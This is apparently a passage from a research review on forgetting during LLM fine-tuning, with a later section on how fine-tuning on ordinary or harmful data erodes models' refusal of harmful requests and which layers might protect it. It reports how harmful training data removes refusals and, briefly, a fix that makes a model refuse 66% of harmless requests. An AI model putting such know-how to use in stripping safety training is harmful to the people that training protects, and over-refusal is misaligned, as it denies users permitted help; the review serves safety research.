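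Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, (10, 0). The first represents a fact and the second a push towards a new answer format. Each later layer increases the second number by 10% and leaves the first unchanged. At the output, the old answer's score is the first number, and the new format's score is twice the second.

| | Initial shift in the second number | Layers still to run | Final shift | Score for the new format | Score for the old answer |
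| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Early change** | 1 | 20 | 6.7 | 13.5 | 10 |
| **Late change** | 3 | 2 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 10 |

Only the early change alters the answer, even though the late change is three times as large. The first number is still 10, so the fact is still there, and this would count as spurious forgetting.

The example only works because later layers enlarge the shift more than the rest of the hidden state. Real models may not always do this. In the layer-skipping tests on Llama 3.1 70B, early layers had more influence than late ones on the layers after them, but not on the next-token prediction. Freezing an equal number of early, middle and late layers in the same model would be a more direct test, provided all versions learned the new task equally well. The biography experiments froze only early layers.

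### CoFiTune: a search over layers

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had already compared layers at different depths in *Balancing Speciality and Versatility*, though with models that are now old. They worked mainly with Chinese versions of Llama with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned separately on finance, law, maths and answering questions from a given text. They looked for the layers that gave the highest sum of two scores, one for the new skill and one averaging general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

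For the 40-layer model, they first trained different blocks of 20 layers, and training layers 11 to 30 worked best. They then tried blocks of ten within this range and chose layers 11 to 20. Finally, they trained only the attention or only the MLPs in these layers, and training the MLPs worked better. On all four tasks and in both models, the best choice was the MLPs between 25% and 50% of the depth. Using the same range without a new search also outperformed other methods in a model with 33 billion parameters and in BLOOMZ, a model from a different family.

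Training the first half of the network taught the new skill well but did the most damage to old abilities. Training the last half did the least damage but also taught the least. Further tests suggested that the first quarter was the most sensitive part, especially its MLPs. These results support freezing early layers and are evidence against a general rule of freezing late ones. But a model that learns less usually forgets less, so the low damage from training late layers doesn't prove that they are safer to train.

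The full method, CoFiTune, trains the chosen MLPs and makes smaller changes to neurons that seem important for general abilities. These are the results for the model with 13 billion parameters, with scores out of 100:

| Method | Finance: new skill | Finance: old abilities | Maths: new skill | Maths: old abilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 37.7 | 52.0 | 7.6 | 52.0 |
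| All weights | 47.6 | 40.1 | 14.0 | 45.1 |
| LoRA | 41.8 | 48.0 | 8.4 | 47.9 |
| CoFiTune | 43.5 | 49.5 | 11.2 | 51.3 |

CoFiTune prevented about 79% of the loss of old abilities in finance and 90% in maths. Making smaller changes to important neurons added only 0.3 to 0.5 points to scores on old abilities, so most of the benefit came from choosing which layers to train and training only their MLPs.

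Zhang and colleagues report that CoFiTune reaches over 90% of full fine-tuning's new-skill score on average. This makes the gap in learning look smaller than it is, because the finance score before any fine-tuning was already 79% of the full fine-tuning score. CoFiTune improved the score only 59% as much as full fine-tuning in finance and 56% as much in maths. The combined score for finance was also higher before fine-tuning (89.7) than after full fine-tuning (87.7), so a search that maximises it will tend to choose layers whose training changes the model little.

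### Function vectors: when the wrong task takes over

If a model keeps its knowledge but fails to apply it, one explanation is that it is doing the wrong task. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied this using function vectors, which represent the task a model infers from its prompt, such as giving a word's opposite. These vectors come from attention heads, the units that work in parallel within a layer's attention step. To find them, the researchers did the following:

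1. They gave the model prompts with ten worked examples of a task and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the model usually failed. They then replaced one head's output with its average from the first step and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.
3. They chose the ten heads with the largest average effect across many tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on it.

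In Llama 2 7B, all ten heads were in layers 9 to 16 of 32, and in Llama 2 13B they were in layers 10 to 19 of 40. Zhang and colleagues chose to train roughly the same range of layers, although they trained MLPs rather than attention. The heads were more spread out in other models. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, a few were close to the output, so freezing a fixed range of layers would not protect all of them.

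The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune four models on sequences of tasks and tested them on other benchmarks along the way. When a benchmark's function vector moved away from its original direction, the score usually fell, and when it moved back, the score tended to recover. For HellaSwag, a common-sense test, the similarity between the old and new vectors accounted for 87% of the variation in Llama 2 7B's scores over one sequence, but that sequence had only five stages, so the figure is based on very few points. With 40 points per benchmark from different models and sequences, the relationship was still clear on three of the four tests. There was no relationship on the fourth, counting objects, where the models didn't forget. Changes in the weights or in the last layer's hidden states predicted forgetting less well than changes in the function vector.

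Jiang and colleagues describe the model's answer as a mixture over possible tasks:

**P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) · P(task | prompt)**

Suppose the old task's function gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the new task's function gives it 0.1. If the model puts 95% of the weight on the old task, the right answer has a probability of 0.86. If fine-tuning reduces this weight to 30%, the probability falls to 0.34, even though the old function still gives the right answer a probability of 0.9.

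To test whether the old function survives, the researchers added the original function vector back to the hidden states of fine-tuned models. This raised HellaSwag scores by 7.3 points on average in one set of experiments. In another, subtracting the new task's vector raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. Subtraction gives more convincing evidence because it removes something that fine-tuning introduced. Adding a function vector also improved the original Llama 2, which had forgotten nothing, so the gain from adding one to a fine-tuned model doesn't prove that it reversed the forgetting.

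Each gain is also the largest the researchers found after trying the intervention at several layers, and neither intervention undid all the forgetting. The results therefore show only that the old function partly survives fine-tuning.

They then used this idea in a training method that penalises changes in the outputs of the ten heads and keeps the model's predictions close to those it would make with the original function vector added. This protects what particular parts of the network do without freezing any layers.

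### Replay, LoRA, pruning and learning rates

Replay was by far the best remedy in the biography experiment, but what it protects depends on the examples one replays. Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on five text-writing tasks in turn and compared their penalty with replaying examples from the earlier tasks in the sequence:

| Method | General benchmarks | The five new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
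| Before fine-tuning | 56.6 | – |
| LoRA | 45.5 | 21.1 |
| Replay of earlier tasks | 46.5 | 28.5 |
| LoRA with the function-vector penalty | 53.3 | 24.2 |

Replay did best on the tasks whose examples it repeated, but did little to preserve the general abilities the model had before fine-tuning. Preserving those abilities with replay would require suitable examples, but the developers of most open models don't publish their original training data.

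Pruning needs no old data and takes place after fine-tuning. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, undo some of the weight changes and keep the rest. Undoing the smallest 90% of changes left the new skill almost unaffected but didn't restore enough of the old abilities. They therefore scored each change by its size relative to the original weight as well:

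**Score = |ΔW| − average|W| · |ΔW| / |W|**

where W is the original weight and ΔW is the change. This equals |ΔW| · (1 − average|W| / |W|), so the method first undoes changes to weights that were smaller than average. If the average is 0.02, a change of 0.001 scores 0.0005 when the original weight was 0.04, but −0.001 when it was 0.01.

They compared this with CoFiTune and LoRA on Llama 3 8B. In each pair below, the first number is the average on four general benchmarks and the second is the score on the new task:

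| Method | Does one sentence follow from another? | Answering questions | Filling gaps in sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 62.0 / 81.9 | 62.0 / 91.3 | 62.0 / 51.9 |
| All weights | 14.0 / 89.0 | 12.4 / 96.6 | 17.1 / 82.0 |
| CoFiTune | 61.8 / 88.2 | 59.6 / 96.0 | 61.7 / 81.3 |
| LoRA | 62.0 / 86.6 | 62.0 / 95.5 | 61.4 / 81.0 |
| Pruning | 62.4 / 89.7 | 62.9 / 96.4 | 61.8 / 82.4 |

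Training selected layers gave slightly better new-task scores than LoRA on all three tasks, but preserved less general ability on question answering. Pruning matched or beat both without choosing layers by depth. Most differences between the three methods are small compared with the damage from ordinary full fine-tuning, which lowered the general average by 45 to 50 points. On these tasks, then, limiting the changes in some way mattered much more than limiting them to particular layers.

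LoRA did much worse in a comparison from May 2026. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, taught two models facts about 200 invented authors. Their method, FINCH, adjusts the learning rate to the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the current training examples:

**Learning rate = κ / √loss**

Here κ is a constant. The rate halves when the loss rises from 1 to 4 and doubles when it falls from 1 to 0.25. The model therefore takes small steps early, when the material is unfamiliar, and larger ones later. In practice, the method smooths the loss over recent batches and caps the rate.

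| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts (%) | Qwen3-4B: change in old abilities | Llama 3 8B: new facts (%) | Llama 3 8B: change in old abilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| All weights, usual rate | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| All weights, small rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

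The small fixed learning rate reduced forgetting mainly by making the model learn less. With FINCH, the model learned the facts and avoided most of the forgetting, even though every layer could change. This is strong evidence that freezing layers isn't necessary, although the comparison didn't include freezing.

Why FINCH works is less certain. Prashant and colleagues derive it from an upper limit on how much a model can forget in one step. This limit grows with the learning rate times the square root of the loss. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, where a high loss can lead to a large step, but they trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam in which the loss has less influence on step size. FINCH does slow training at the start, when the biography model collapsed. But lowering that model's learning rate throughout training only delayed the collapse, so it would be worth testing whether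 FINCH prevents it.

Zheng and colleagues combined freezing with a lower learning rate when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on maths. A learning rate of 0.00002 lowered the model's average on five general benchmarks from 68.9 to 22.7. At a quarter of that rate the average was 64.2, and freezing the first layer as well raised it to 66.1. The lower rate therefore prevented most of the damage. Freezing the layer barely changed maths scores. In Mistral AI's 8-billion-parameter model, freezing helped more, raising the general average from 57.4 to 64.0 at the lower rate.

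Much of Llama's collapse at the higher rate was probably spurious too. It scored 8.8% on a set of yes-or-no questions, where guessing should give about 50%, and 12.2% on HellaSwag, where guessing among the four options should give about 25%.

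## Refusal of harmful requests: protecting a few layers

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with crime and other harm. Fine-tuning can undo this training even when the new examples look harmless. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on 1,000 random examples from Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions. They then gave the models requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and used a classifier to count the harmful answers:

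| Model | Before (%) | After Alpaca (%) | After Dolly (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.5 | 15.0 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 18.5 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.0 | 11.0 | 36.0 |

The damage also depends on the test. On another benchmark, Llama 3's rate fell slightly after training on Alpaca, from 8.6% to 6.6%.

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) argued that a short block of consecutive layers lets a model tell harmful questions from ordinary ones, and that freezing this block during fine-tuning preserves refusals.

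### Finding the block

They first recorded the hidden state at the last token of 100 harmful and 100 ordinary questions, at every layer. Any two questions have different hidden states, so they compared two kinds of random pair and measured the angle between the vectors in each:

**Gap(l) = average angle(ordinary, harmful) − average angle(ordinary, ordinary)**

If two ordinary questions are 40 degrees apart on average, and an ordinary question and a harmful one are 55 degrees apart, the gap is 15 degrees. The gap was close to zero in the first few layers, then widened quickly and levelled off. The layers where it widened gave a first estimate of the block.

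Harmful questions also use different words from harmless ones, which could produce a gap by itself. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that a classifier using only the words could separate Alpaca from a common set of harmful requests almost perfectly. But if wording alone caused the gap, it would also appear in models that had never learned to refuse. According to Baek's seminar slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, the pre-trained versions of the models had no such gap. Phi-3 could not be compared because its developer had not released a pre-trained version.

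To set the boundaries of the block, Li, Yao and colleagues used over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless question such as how to kill a Python process. They multiplied the weights in a run of layers by a constant, counted refusals on 731 such questions, then extended the run by one layer and counted again. Adding a layer from the block should increase refusals, while adding an unrelated layer should dilute the effect. If runs ending at layers 11, 12 and 13 gave 270, 280 and 260 refusals, for example, the block would end at layer 12.

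These are the resulting blocks, with relative depths that assume the numbering starts at 0:

| Model | Block | Layers in total | Relative depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 6–12 | 32 | 19–41% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6–14 | 32 | 19–47% |
| Gemma 2B | 6–11 | 18 | 33–67% |
| Phi-3 mini | 11–15 | 32 | 34–50% |

### Where does the block end?

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the first step with nine new sets of harmful questions and found that the gap widened at about the same layers each time. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports the same pattern.

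The second step did not replicate. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so Li, Su and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the answers. Its judgements agreed closely with a human's. They kept the original lower boundary and looked for the upper one using the original questions and two new sets. In Llama 2, refusals peaked when the block ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29, and in Llama 3 at layer 13, 16 or 28. Gemma's curve on the original questions was too smooth to give a precise boundary. The end of the block therefore seems to depend on the questions as well as the model.

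Li, Li and colleagues scaled one layer at a time and found that refusals were most sensitive to layer 13 in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and to layer 18 in Qwen 2.5. Layer 13 is just outside the published block for Llama 3. But they searched only from layer 11 onwards, so they could have missed an important layer between 6 and 10.

Li, Su and colleagues also examined three methods that pick out individual weights or neurons instead of layers. They applied each method to ten sets of harmful questions, then divided the number of components picked out for all ten sets by the number picked out for at least one. Most of these ratios were between 0.28 and 0.72, and all fell below 0.4 once they excluded components that also mattered for ordinary questions.

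This is a strict standard. If each set had a 90% chance of including any given one of 1,000 safety components, only about 350 would appear in all ten sets, a ratio of 0.35, although any two sets would have a ratio of about 0.82. The low figures show that the methods don't reliably mark exact boundaries, but they don't rule out that safety has a location.

### Freezing the block, or an equal block elsewhere

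Li, Yao and colleagues report that freezing their block preserved much of the models' safety while maintaining performance on the new task. Baek's slides report a much lower rate of harmful answers than after full fine-tuning, with similar task performance. But freezing any seven of Llama 3's 32 layers leaves less of the model to change, which could by itself preserve some safety. Showing that the position matters requires a comparison with freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

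Lee and colleagues ran this control on the same four models, using training data that consisted entirely of harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models explicitly refused, with the range over three training runs:

| Model | Before | Nothing frozen | Published block frozen | Equal later block frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 98–100 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0 |
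| Llama 2 7B | 99–100 | 1–13 | 0–10 | 5–14 |
| Gemma 2B | 93–97 | 1–9 | 12–19 | 4–15 |
| Phi-3 mini | 99–100 | 1 | 1–5 | 0–3 |

The published block gave almost no protection and was not clearly better than the control in any model. This is strong evidence against relying on it when someone deliberately trains a model on harmful data, but it doesn't show whether the block's position matters when the data are harmless, which is more common when a company adapts a model. Lee and colleagues describe the original tests as using ordinary data or data with a hidden trigger, although Baek's slides also list harmful data as a scenario.

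Another of their experiments comes closer to ordinary use. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 examples, of which 5% were harmful, as might happen by accident. In this test they froze either the first 18 layers or the last 18:

| Version | Harmful requests refused (%) | Loss on the ordinary task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 92–96 | 1.94 |
| Nothing frozen | 0–10 | 1.44–1.53 |
| First 18 layers frozen | 74–92 | 1.52–1.56 |
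| Last 18 layers frozen | 2–6 | 1.35–1.37 |

The position of the frozen layers clearly mattered here. Freezing the first 18 layers preserved most refusals, and the model still learned most of the task. It learned slightly less than the version with nothing frozen, but that can hardly explain so many more refusals. The protection was mostly gone when 15% of the examples were harmful. The frozen layers included every early layer as well as the depths where the published blocks lie in other Llama models, so the result doesn't show which of them protected the refusals.

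Counting only explicit refusals also misses some of the benefit. In six models, including OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, freezing the early-to-middle layers reduced the share of unsafe answers after training on purely harmful data, although it did not bring refusals back. In OLMo 2 13B, that share fell from 89–95% to 23–63%. Freezing an equal number of late layers had almost no such effect. Many of the safer answers repeated the request and then called it illegal or unethical, which did not count as refusing.

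All the models in these freezing tests date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 14 billion parameters. The results may not carry over to much larger models with different safety training.

### Recognising harm and producing a refusal

A model might stop refusing because it no longer recognises harmful requests, or because it recognises them and answers anyway. Lee and colleagues trained linear probes on the six original models and applied them unchanged after harmful fine-tuning had removed the refusals. Given one harmful and one ordinary request, the probes still ranked the harmful one higher in 75 to 99.5% of cases, depending on the model and layer. A classifier using only the words of the requests did so in about 84% of cases, and the probes were more accurate in 67 of 72 comparisons.

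The information was therefore mostly still there, but the scores had often shifted so far that the probes' old cut-off no longer worked. Probe results alone don't show that the model still used the information.

New probes separated the requests almost as well in models that had never learned to refuse. They reached 91 to 94% in three of these models, compared with 95 to 98% in their safety-trained counterparts. This is compatible with the finding that pre-trained models had no gap in angle, because an angle depends on the whole hidden state and barely changes when the difference lies in a few small directions, while a probe can pick out just those directions. Safety training may enlarge a distinction that the model already makes rather than create one.

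Lee and colleagues copied the original model's hidden states, one layer at a time, into the model that had stopped refusing, to find where refusal could be recovered. Refusals returned abruptly about halfway through four of the six models, 65% of the way through Qwen 2.5 14B and 81% of the way through Yi 1.5 9B. For the Llama models, this is later than the published blocks.

Like the layers identified by causal tracing of facts, the recovery depth may not be where refusal comes from or the best place to intervene. When the researchers froze every layer up to this depth and repeated the harmful fine-tuning, the models again stopped refusing. In Llama 3.1 8B, the recovery depth moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. Changes in the later layers were enough to override whatever the frozen layers still computed.

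Other studies also find signs of refusal late in the network. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), words such as "sorry" appear among the predictions in a safety-trained model's later layers. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) examined Llama, Qwen and Gemma in eight languages and found safety signals mostly in late layers and none in early ones. Only Llama had peaks in the middle layers, at 14, 18 and 19, all later than the published block for Llama 3.

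Copying weights between models gives some support to an earlier location for refusal. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied parts of a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They did this for two pairs of models and tested each hybrid on 30 harmful requests per benchmark, chosen because the safety-trained model refused them and the other didn't. Copying all the MLPs restored 4 to 27 of the 30 refusals, at least 2.7 times as many as copying all the attention weights. When they added MLPs in blocks of four layers, always choosing the block that helped most, layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches.

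These layers lie within the published block for Llama 3, but their effect depends on other layers too. In five of the six searches, adding more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced the number of refusals. On one benchmark, copying the first half of the Llama model restored 18 refusals and copying the second half restored none, but in the Qwen-based pair the first half restored 8 and the second half 9.

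Early-to-middle MLPs may help the model treat a request as harmful, and later layers may turn this into a refusal, which would explain all these results. If so, damage at either stage could stop a model from refusing. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training is fragile because it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. This is compatible with a role for particular layers, but it suggests that protecting the opening words of a refusal may matter as much as protecting any particular layers.

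### A conflict with the general advice

The layers that Li, Yao and colleagues would freeze are largely those that other researchers recommend training. CoFiTune trains the MLPs between 25% and 50% of the depth, which in a 32-layer Llama means layers 8 to 15. These include the MLPs that restored the most refusals in Zong's experiments. In OLMo 2 7B, training the layers at 20 to 40% of the depth gave the best results on school maths, and this is almost the same range as Llama 3's safety block. Neither study's measure of retained abilities included refusals, so a method that preserves general knowledge might still weaken safety.

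Freezing early layers conflicts less with protecting refusals, but it may cover too few layers. In the earlier tests on Llama 3 8B, researchers froze at most the first six layers, and the published safety block begins with the seventh. The version of Llama 3.1 that kept most of its refusals had more than half its layers frozen. Freezing that many might be a workable compromise when the new task needs little change to the model, but the evidence comes from one model and a small training set.

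Several methods avoid choosing in advance which layers to protect. *SafeMERGE* compares layers after fine-tuning and merges a layer with its safety-trained counterpart only if the layer has moved away from safe behaviour. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, separate the neurons that matter for safety from those the model needs for general work. *RefusalGuard* (2026) preserves the arrangement of refusal-related hidden states during training. It reports the most damage in middle-to-late layers. Preserving the arrangement too strongly begins to reduce performance on the new task.

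Li, Li and colleagues filter the training data. They compare each example's hidden state at the most sensitive layer with the average states for safe and unsafe answers, and remove the examples most similar to the unsafe ones. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on code, the harmful-answer rate was 10.3% with filtering and 14.5% with a random selection of examples, and filtering did not reduce the coding score. On maths data, the rate was 14.5% with both methods.

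A method can also restore refusals by making the model refuse too much. When Lee and colleagues added the original refusal direction back to a damaged Qwen model's hidden states, the model refused 98% of harmful requests, almost as many as the original model had. But it also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests, none of which the original model had refused.
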